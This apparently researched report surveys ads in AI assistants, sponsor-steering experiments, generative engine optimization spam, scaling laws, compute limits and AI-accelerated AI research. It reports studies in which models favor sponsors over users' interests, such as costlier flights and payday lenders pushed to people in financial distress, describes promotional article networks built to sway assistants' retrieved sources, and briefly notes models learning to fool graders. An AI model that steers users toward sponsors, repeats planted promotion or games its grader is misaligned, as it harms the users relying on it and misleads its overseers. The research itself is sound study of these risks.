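Other companies had made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a paper from May 2026, lists ads above, below and sometimes within Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. The paper found no official documentation of paid ads in the Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek, and Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of them. People who disliked ads therefore had alternatives, which made AI assistants different from search around 2010.

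Whether the ads change the answers is much harder to establish. OpenAI says they don't, and that it labels the ads, places them apart from the answer, and chooses them by the topic of the conversation and the user's history. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but this is weak evidence, because a bias that nobody noticed wouldn't affect trust either. In September OpenAI also began to test business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. A sponsored agent may be harder to keep apart from ordinary answers than a labeled box.

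*Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), from the marketing blog KampaignLab, reports that 88% of advertisers don't appear among the sources of the answer beside their ad. This is roughly what one would expect if ads and answers were separate. But to tell whether the other 12% got any help, one would need to know how often assistants cite the same companies when they haven't bought an ad.

### What happens when a model has a sponsor

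*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favor sponsoring airlines. Each model then chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time.

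In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, so a user who knows to ask for one can largely avoid this kind of steering.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of only 4.7% because a setting had cut off the grading model's replies. They also tested a case where a table is unlikely to help. When told to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned one to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

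A model can also favor an advertiser without being told to. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. To have this effect, the ad must have been in the models' input.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, neither practice occurs in ChatGPT. OpenAI also kept ads away from health topics at the start of its test. The experiments therefore measure how much damage a company could do by breaking such a promise, not the effect of ChatGPT's live ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale study of the live ads, but it covers who sees them rather than how they affect users.

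Researchers could use OpenAI's opt-out to test whether advertising biases the assistant's answers. They could put the same shopping questions to free accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers name each advertiser. A difference would be strong evidence of bias, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, since a bias built into the model would affect both groups.

Even if ads did affect answers, better models might make up for it in many uses. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve ads while they answered lowered their scores on some benchmarks by roughly 2%, a small loss compared with the gains a new model can bring. Somebody who wants help with algebra would hardly notice, but somebody choosing a flight could do worse with a strong model that favors sponsors than with a mediocre one that doesn't.

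Steering of this kind would also be hard to spot. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* gives the example of an assistant that recommends a hotel chain. The user can't tell from the answer whether each mention was paid for.

### The new form of search spam

Companies can influence assistants without buying ads. An assistant with a search tool writes its answer from the pages it retrieves, so whoever writes those pages can influence the answer. Marketers call trying to do this generative engine optimization, or GEO. Much of it is harmless, such as making a page clearer. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, points out that helpful edits and attacks both work by changing the text the model reads, which makes it difficult to block the attacks while allowing the helpful edits.

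The best evidence on the scale of the problem comes from China. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a company they had made up. They then searched for the names of other clients the same accounts had promoted, which led them to a total of 3,755 accounts on three platforms. In the 1,985 accounts they analyzed, they found about 466,000 likely promotional articles, mostly for ordinary goods and services. Many were rankings with the client at the top. On Bilibili, one of the three platforms, the median account had nine followers, so the network evidently relied on search engines and assistants to find its articles.

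Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, the kinds of shopping questions that the articles were meant to answer. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that could still be retrieved, and accounts in the network had written 4.5% of them. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that names the client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. By the narrower count, the share was 18% for Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, and zero for ChatGPT. The share is probably much lower across all the questions people ask, because the network had targeted the kinds used in this test.

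It is less clear that the articles worked. In a second round of questions, assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, a high rate for mostly little-known companies, and leading brands in 68%. But clients with more articles were named no more often than those with fewer, and some had independent coverage that could explain why assistants named them.

One bicycle maker's campaign produced both outcomes. The network published 1,185 articles naming the company. Many of them promoted a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle brands, with the company as king. Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the company's title to commercial promotion.

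Search spammers had to push a page up the rankings, often by building networks of links, and then get people to click on it. A GEO article only has to be among the pages an assistant retrieves, and the reader may never see it. But a model can compare claims across its sources, which a word-matching engine couldn't do. When Tang and colleagues asked about a stock-advice firm that the network had defended, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty. AI companies, like Google before them, will probably have to put some of their effort into keeping answers from getting worse.

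### Speech recognition took much longer

People compare AI assistants to search engines because search turned out well. Speech recognition is a less encouraging precedent, and in one respect a closer one, because its developers also wanted a machine that people could talk to. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many others in the field were convinced that natural spoken dialogue was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades.

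Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was perhaps the most persistent in predicting that speech recognition would become mainstream. Pieraccini cites Matthew Paul Thomas's 2005 list of the public predictions Gates made from 1997 onwards. Gates gave the dates 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015, though not in that order.

How wrong he was depends on what "mainstream" means. Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and by 2015 it was quite normal to dictate a message to a phone. His latest date holds up reasonably well for recognition, the step that turns speech into text, though he gave six dates spread over 13 years, so one of them was likely to come close. But by Pieraccini's account, meeting the 1990s expectations for conversation took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

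Siri and Amazon's Alexa show that a product can stay much the same while part of its technology improves. One program turned the user's speech into text. A second matched the text to an item on a list of known requests, such as setting a timer, and a third ran the code that engineers had written for that item. Speech recognition kept improving, but a request that wasn't on the list failed even if the assistant had transcribed it correctly, and developers had to add new abilities more or less one at a time. Ten years after Siri's launch, people still used voice assistants mainly for things like music, timers and the weather. Users who expected good conversation had to wait for large language models. Amazon released Alexa in 2014 and announced Alexa+, a version built on such models, in February 2025.

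Today's assistants don't have that bottleneck, because a language model will attempt almost any request. They are also already far more useful than the speech systems of the 1990s were. But fixing a remaining fault, perhaps hallucination, may require a new method, and nobody can predict when one will be invented. Pieraccini expects language models to mature and then give way to other kinds of models that solve many of their problems, but he gives no date.

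### How far two precedents can go

The history of search engines shows that serious faults in a new information product can mostly disappear within about seven years, but speech recognition shows that brilliant people, rich companies and an obvious market don't guarantee this. We can't tell from either case which way AI assistants will go.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession illustrates how little we can learn from two precedents. After s successes in n tries, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no precedents, the chance is 1/2. Counting search as a success raises it to 2/3, and adding speech recognition as a failure brings it back to 1/2. Even this gives the precedents too much weight, because the rule assumes that the cases are of the same kind and weren't chosen for their outcomes, while people who compare ChatGPT with early Google usually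 pick Google because they know it succeeded.

The rule also reduces each case to a yes or a no, while early users want to know how fast assistants will improve. Even for search engines, the speed of improvement depends heavily on the measure. Their indexes grew much faster than the share of searchers who said they always found what they wanted.

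## What has made assistants better, and can it continue?

Precedents are such weak evidence that a forecast has to rest on what has improved AI assistants so far. AI companies have trained models with more compute and more text, and used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length. Lately they have also used AI in AI research. Some of these methods have much more room for further gains than others.

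### What ten times the compute buys

Companies begin by pretraining a model on text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the prediction error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. Researchers call this number the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 90% chance would have a loss of 0.11.

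Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. In its simplest form, the curve is:

L(C) = L₀ × (C / C₀)^(−0.05)

Here L₀ is the loss of a model trained with compute C₀, and L(C) is the predicted loss with compute C. With ten times the compute, the last factor is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11%.

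| Compute | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 89% |
| 100× | 79% |
| 1,000× | 71% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% |

Steady gains therefore need exponential growth in compute. If a company only added the same amount each year, its progress would soon slow. Going from one unit of compute to two cuts the loss by 3.4%, but going from ten to eleven cuts it by only 0.5%.

Later formulas include a minimum loss, because nobody could predict every word of a text. The percentages then apply only to the loss above that minimum, which makes the returns on compute somewhat worse than the table suggests.

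### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

An 11% cut in loss from ten times the compute can reflect a large improvement on hard tokens, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most are easy. Even a weak model can predict what follows "the United States of", so a better model gains mostly at the few hard points, such as the line of a proof where the argument either works or fails. Suppose the average loss falls by 0.01, and the whole gain comes from one token in a hundred. The right answer becomes 2.7 times as likely at those tokens, which could mean a rise from 20% to 54%.

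Small gains in accuracy also compound over long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. At 99.5% per step it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

OpenAI's published figures show that a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on computer code held back from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the model that did the mathematics.

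With an exponent of 0.05, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute. This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from other data and OpenAI's methods have also improved.

Pretraining loss has fallen unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.16 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

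The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, which leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against compute, which would help show whether the sudden fall came from bigger training runs or better methods. If it came from bigger runs, continuing at that rate would soon become very expensive.

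Scaling laws also don't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Nobody forecast which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when he saw it. OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about seven times the compute under the simple formula, but nobody knows whether an assistant would then write a better cover letter.

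### How fast chips and spending are growing

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10^26) calculations. About half the models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate.

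The supply of chips is now growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A tenfold increase takes about 15 months at the 2023 pace and two and a half years at the current one. If training got a constant share of new chips and methods did not improve, the 11% cut in loss would take twice as long as at the 2023 pace.

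The stock of all AI chips has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but that figure includes the surge of 2023. A company can also make its training runs grow faster than its supply of chips by giving training a larger share of them, but only until it needs those chips to serve customers.

AI companies and their suppliers are spending enormous sums to keep this up. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four companies' total could reach $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and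 Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

The best argument that spending can keep growing is that customers are paying. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Such revenue can buy a lot of chips, but it can't keep growing this fast for long, because one company's sales would soon be larger than most national economies.

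Better methods also let companies do more with the compute they already have. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from getting more out of each unit of compute. The simple formula leaves this out, so it underestimates progress at a fixed budget.

### The supply of human text

A larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found that a company makes the best use of its compute if it increases the size of the model and the amount of text in equal proportion. The compute needed is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text.

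People don't write ten times as much every few years, so companies could run out of new text for training. Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected companies to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. Using twenty times as much text would mean using 400 times the compute. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, that takes about four years, until 2028, which is within the estimated range.

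Companies can stretch the supply of text by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff, Alexander Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as new text. Four times the text supports sixteen times the compute, or about two more years of growth. Companies can also license private archives or train on video and sound.

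The more ambitious solution is synthetic data, which is model-generated text used to train other models. Models trained this way can learn each other's mistakes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Later models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produced nonsense. But companies have no reason to discard their human text when they add synthetic text, and they can filter what they add.

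Filtering works extremely well when a computer can check the result. Suppose a model solves a hard math problem only one time in ten. If it makes 100 attempts, it will almost certainly get at least one right, and the company can train the next model on only the correct solutions. No program can check a biography or medical advice this way, so the company has to rely on people or another model to judge them, and some errors get through.

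OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 suggests that a shortage of text has not yet stopped pretraining from improving. But the company measured that progress on code, for which synthetic data is easiest to check. The result is less encouraging for someone who mainly wants an assistant to know the history of their town, because synthetic data can't supply facts that nobody wrote down.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

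Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including bad text, so companies follow it with reinforcement learning. A company might have the model try the same math problem 16 times, check each answer automatically, and adjust the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns little from that problem, so the most useful tasks are the ones it can do only some of the time.

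Reasoning models came out of this kind of training. Attempts tended to score better when the model wrote out its steps and started again after finding a mistake, so training made this behavior more common. A company can then improve the model's answers without retraining it, by having it write for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models, mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

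Optimists expect these gains to continue because companies can keep making new training tasks. As a model improves, problems that were once too hard for it become useful for training. Companies can also build simulated offices and websites for it to practice in, and train one model to grade another's essays, though if the grader can be fooled, the writing model will learn to fool it.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for what the model learns. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then get a single pass or fail, which contains at most one bit of information. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. A model that practices on one-minute problems gets 60 results an hour, while one that practices on day-long projects gets one a day.

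Ord also argues that much of the recent improvement has come from letting models write more before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 40 times as much to write as one with 500. If he is right, part of the apparent improvement in models comes from spending more on each answer, and that part is the least likely to reach people on free plans.

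His first point, about cost, is strong, but one bit showing whether a model's program works may be worth far more than thousands of bits about which adjective came next. His second point matters less if prices fall quickly, and they have. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. Companies can also train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one that reasoned at length, so later users get much of the benefit without the wait.

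### A slowdown that has not come yet

In February 2026, one forecaster predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling about every three and a half months, twice as fast as before 2024. The forecaster expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can do ten times as much of it and raise its total compute by only 9%. When it uses half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the total, increasing it therefore goes from costing almost nothing extra to being as expensive as increasing any other part of training.

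The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The arithmetic behind the prediction still holds, but pretraining may have taken over as a source of progress. It sped up in early 2026, just when reinforcement learning was expected to be running out of easy growth. The forecaster had also allowed for the possibility that AI would become useful enough to speed up AI research.

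### AI that helps to build better AI

Researchers at an AI company think of experiments, write the code, run it on expensive chips and interpret the results. AI has so far helped most with writing the code. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. In a calculation that some of his METR colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and got no help with the rest. A standard economic formula then puts the increase in a researcher's output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Research also needs compute, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Kwa took a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

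overall speed-up = (increase in labor)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With 2.8 times the labor and the same compute, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. To double the overall pace, a company would need about 3.5 times the labor.

The amount of code may overstate the gain in output, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function, or produce small, convenient programs that nobody really needed. If the code is about twice as wordy as before, the increase in a researcher's output falls to a factor of around 2. People's own estimates aren't a reliable check either. In a METR experiment with software developers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

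### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up by looking at how quickly the resulting models improved. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

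The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for well-defined tasks were nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

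Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI assistance alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to Kwa's estimate of 1.8. The agreement lends both estimates some support, since one starts from lines of code and the other from test scores, but both are rough enough that it could be a coincidence.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The remaining public evidence is mostly a chart of scores, which people have interpreted in different ways.

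Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this evidence settles the matter. He writes that one could argue from the released models alone that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos Preview, its much stronger model of spring 2026, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart and found that a middle position, a leap at Mythos followed by a faster trend, also fits the data quite well. The later trend is then 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if it starts ten weeks after Mythos to give researchers time to make use of the new model.

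| Reading of the chart | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a leap at Mythos and then a faster trend | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the faster trend starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The difference between a leap and a faster trend matters for a forecast because a leap can be a single lucky discovery, like Google's use of links, while a faster trend suggests that something is still speeding up progress. The Mythos leap doesn't seem to have come from AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and would not publish the details. The article also lists extra training compute as a likely cause.

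The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives a more skeptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the late effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, it would be a one-time gain that other companies have already had.

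This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does, but METR also saw the private data and talked to the staff. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The staff themselves disagreed, and one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favored an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic then redacted. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic sped up, probably by somewhat less than a factor of two, but how much AI contributed is much less certain.

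### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in September 2026. By mid-August, the company's research division was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

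Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the 3.1 figure counts the hours agents spend running, whether or not they achieve anything. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday, so Kahn's description of the figure as days of "research output" is too generous. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

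The numbers nevertheless grew quickly, and OpenAI updated them in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

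The OpenAI staff interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence comes from company employees and covers a sample of ideas. If it is accurate, AI had begun to help generate research ideas, a part of research that Kwa's calculation left entirely to humans.

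Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and scores on the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and more investment in the organization.

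Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Things may have changed since October, or he may have meant something looser than a measured speed-up. He gave no figure, so the October report is the better evidence about Google DeepMind. That report also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without making faster progress.

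### Which limits come first

Money and chips set the firmest limit. If the four big companies' spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would reach about $4.3 trillion in 2029, roughly a seventh of current US GDP. Lenders and shareholders would probably balk before then. Growth in compute will therefore probably slow by around the end of the decade, even if there is a buyer for every new chip, and perhaps sooner if revenue is lower than expected.

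The easy growth in reinforcement learning may already be over. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning now takes up so much of training compute that it may be impossible to double its share again. Spending on research agents could run into a similar problem. At OpenAI, the heaviest users' daily bill doubled in about five weeks over the summer, to $7,500. Four more doublings would bring it to $120,000 per researcher. OpenAI's own cost is lower than the list price, but dprkay thinks even a tenfold discount would leave room for only a few more doublings.

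Ordinary users may notice another shortage first. Epoch AI's Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the text AI models produce seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Yet the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If demand still grows faster than capacity, companies will have even more reason to ration their best models, and assistants on cheap plans could improve slowly while the best models improve fast.

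Safety could also become a limit. OpenAI's Pachocki predicted in September that progress would increasingly depend on whether companies can monitor their models, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Such statements don't show whether any company will slow down while its competitors don't.

The other limits are more speculative. Public text written by humans will probably run short within a few years, but nobody knows how well synthetic data can replace it outside subjects like mathematics and programming. It is equally unclear whether a shortage of compute will stop AI from speeding up its own development. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's acceleration rules out the strictest view, that extra labor achieves little without extra chips, because labor grew much faster than before and compute did not. Compute could still become the bottleneck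 later. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labor with the same compute makes research only three and a half times as fast.

A slowdown in the best models would take time to reach most people. As long as prices keep falling, users of free assistants could see them improve for a year or more after the best models stop getting better.

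## Has measured capability sped up, held steady or slowed?

On the measures researchers use most, AI models started to improve faster in 2024 and had not slowed by November 2026. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, and it shows much more clearly that progress sped up than by how much.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks because models eventually score near the maximum on any single one. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

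The theory gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty. The chance P of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model two units better has an 88% chance, and a model two units worse has a 12% chance. This S-shaped relationship is called a logistic curve. The ECI treats a whole benchmark like a question, and a model's score on it like the chance of a correct answer.

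Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On a harder benchmark B scores 12%, so that benchmark is two units above B. A newer model, C, scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so it is also two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. On the easy benchmark C would score 98% and a model two units better than C would score 99.8%, so scores on a saturated benchmark barely differ between strong models.

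A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. The formula depends only on the gaps between ability and difficulty, so Epoch AI could set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses nearly the same curve but replaces abstract difficulty with the time a skilled person needs for the task. At the start of 2026 its collection had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. METR had no usable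 timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each model then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits this curve to the results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

P is the chance of success, and t is the time a person needs. α stands for the model's ability, and β for how quickly its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). With an invented β of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would have these chances:

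| Time a person needs | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

Anyone who wanted this model to succeed 80% of the time would have to limit it to tasks of about 12 minutes.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, though people often misread it as how long an AI agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also bases its comparison on a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than somebody who already knows the project.

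A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. GPT-5, for example, had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model had succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

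### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It took the logarithm of the time horizon so that a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line. It then fitted eight curves to each measure.

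| Curve | What it assumes about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant throughout |
| Reasoning split | One constant pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | Keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a fitted power of time |
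| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a particular date |

Because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, Epoch AI tested each curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted the curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error over the following six months. It then added one more release to the data and repeated the test. It had decided in advance to use six months as the main test period, and also checked the next release alone and periods of three, nine and twelve months.

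The results could also depend on which models went into the data, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. Companies now release models more often, which alone can make progress look faster, so one version drew straight lines between record-setting models. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

Epoch AI found strong evidence in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index that progress had sped up since 2023. Across the three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-time jump and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate. This is a serious gap for forecasting, because the separate trends imply a faster but constant pace from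 now on, while a hyperbola, one of the other curves, implies that progress will accelerate without limit.

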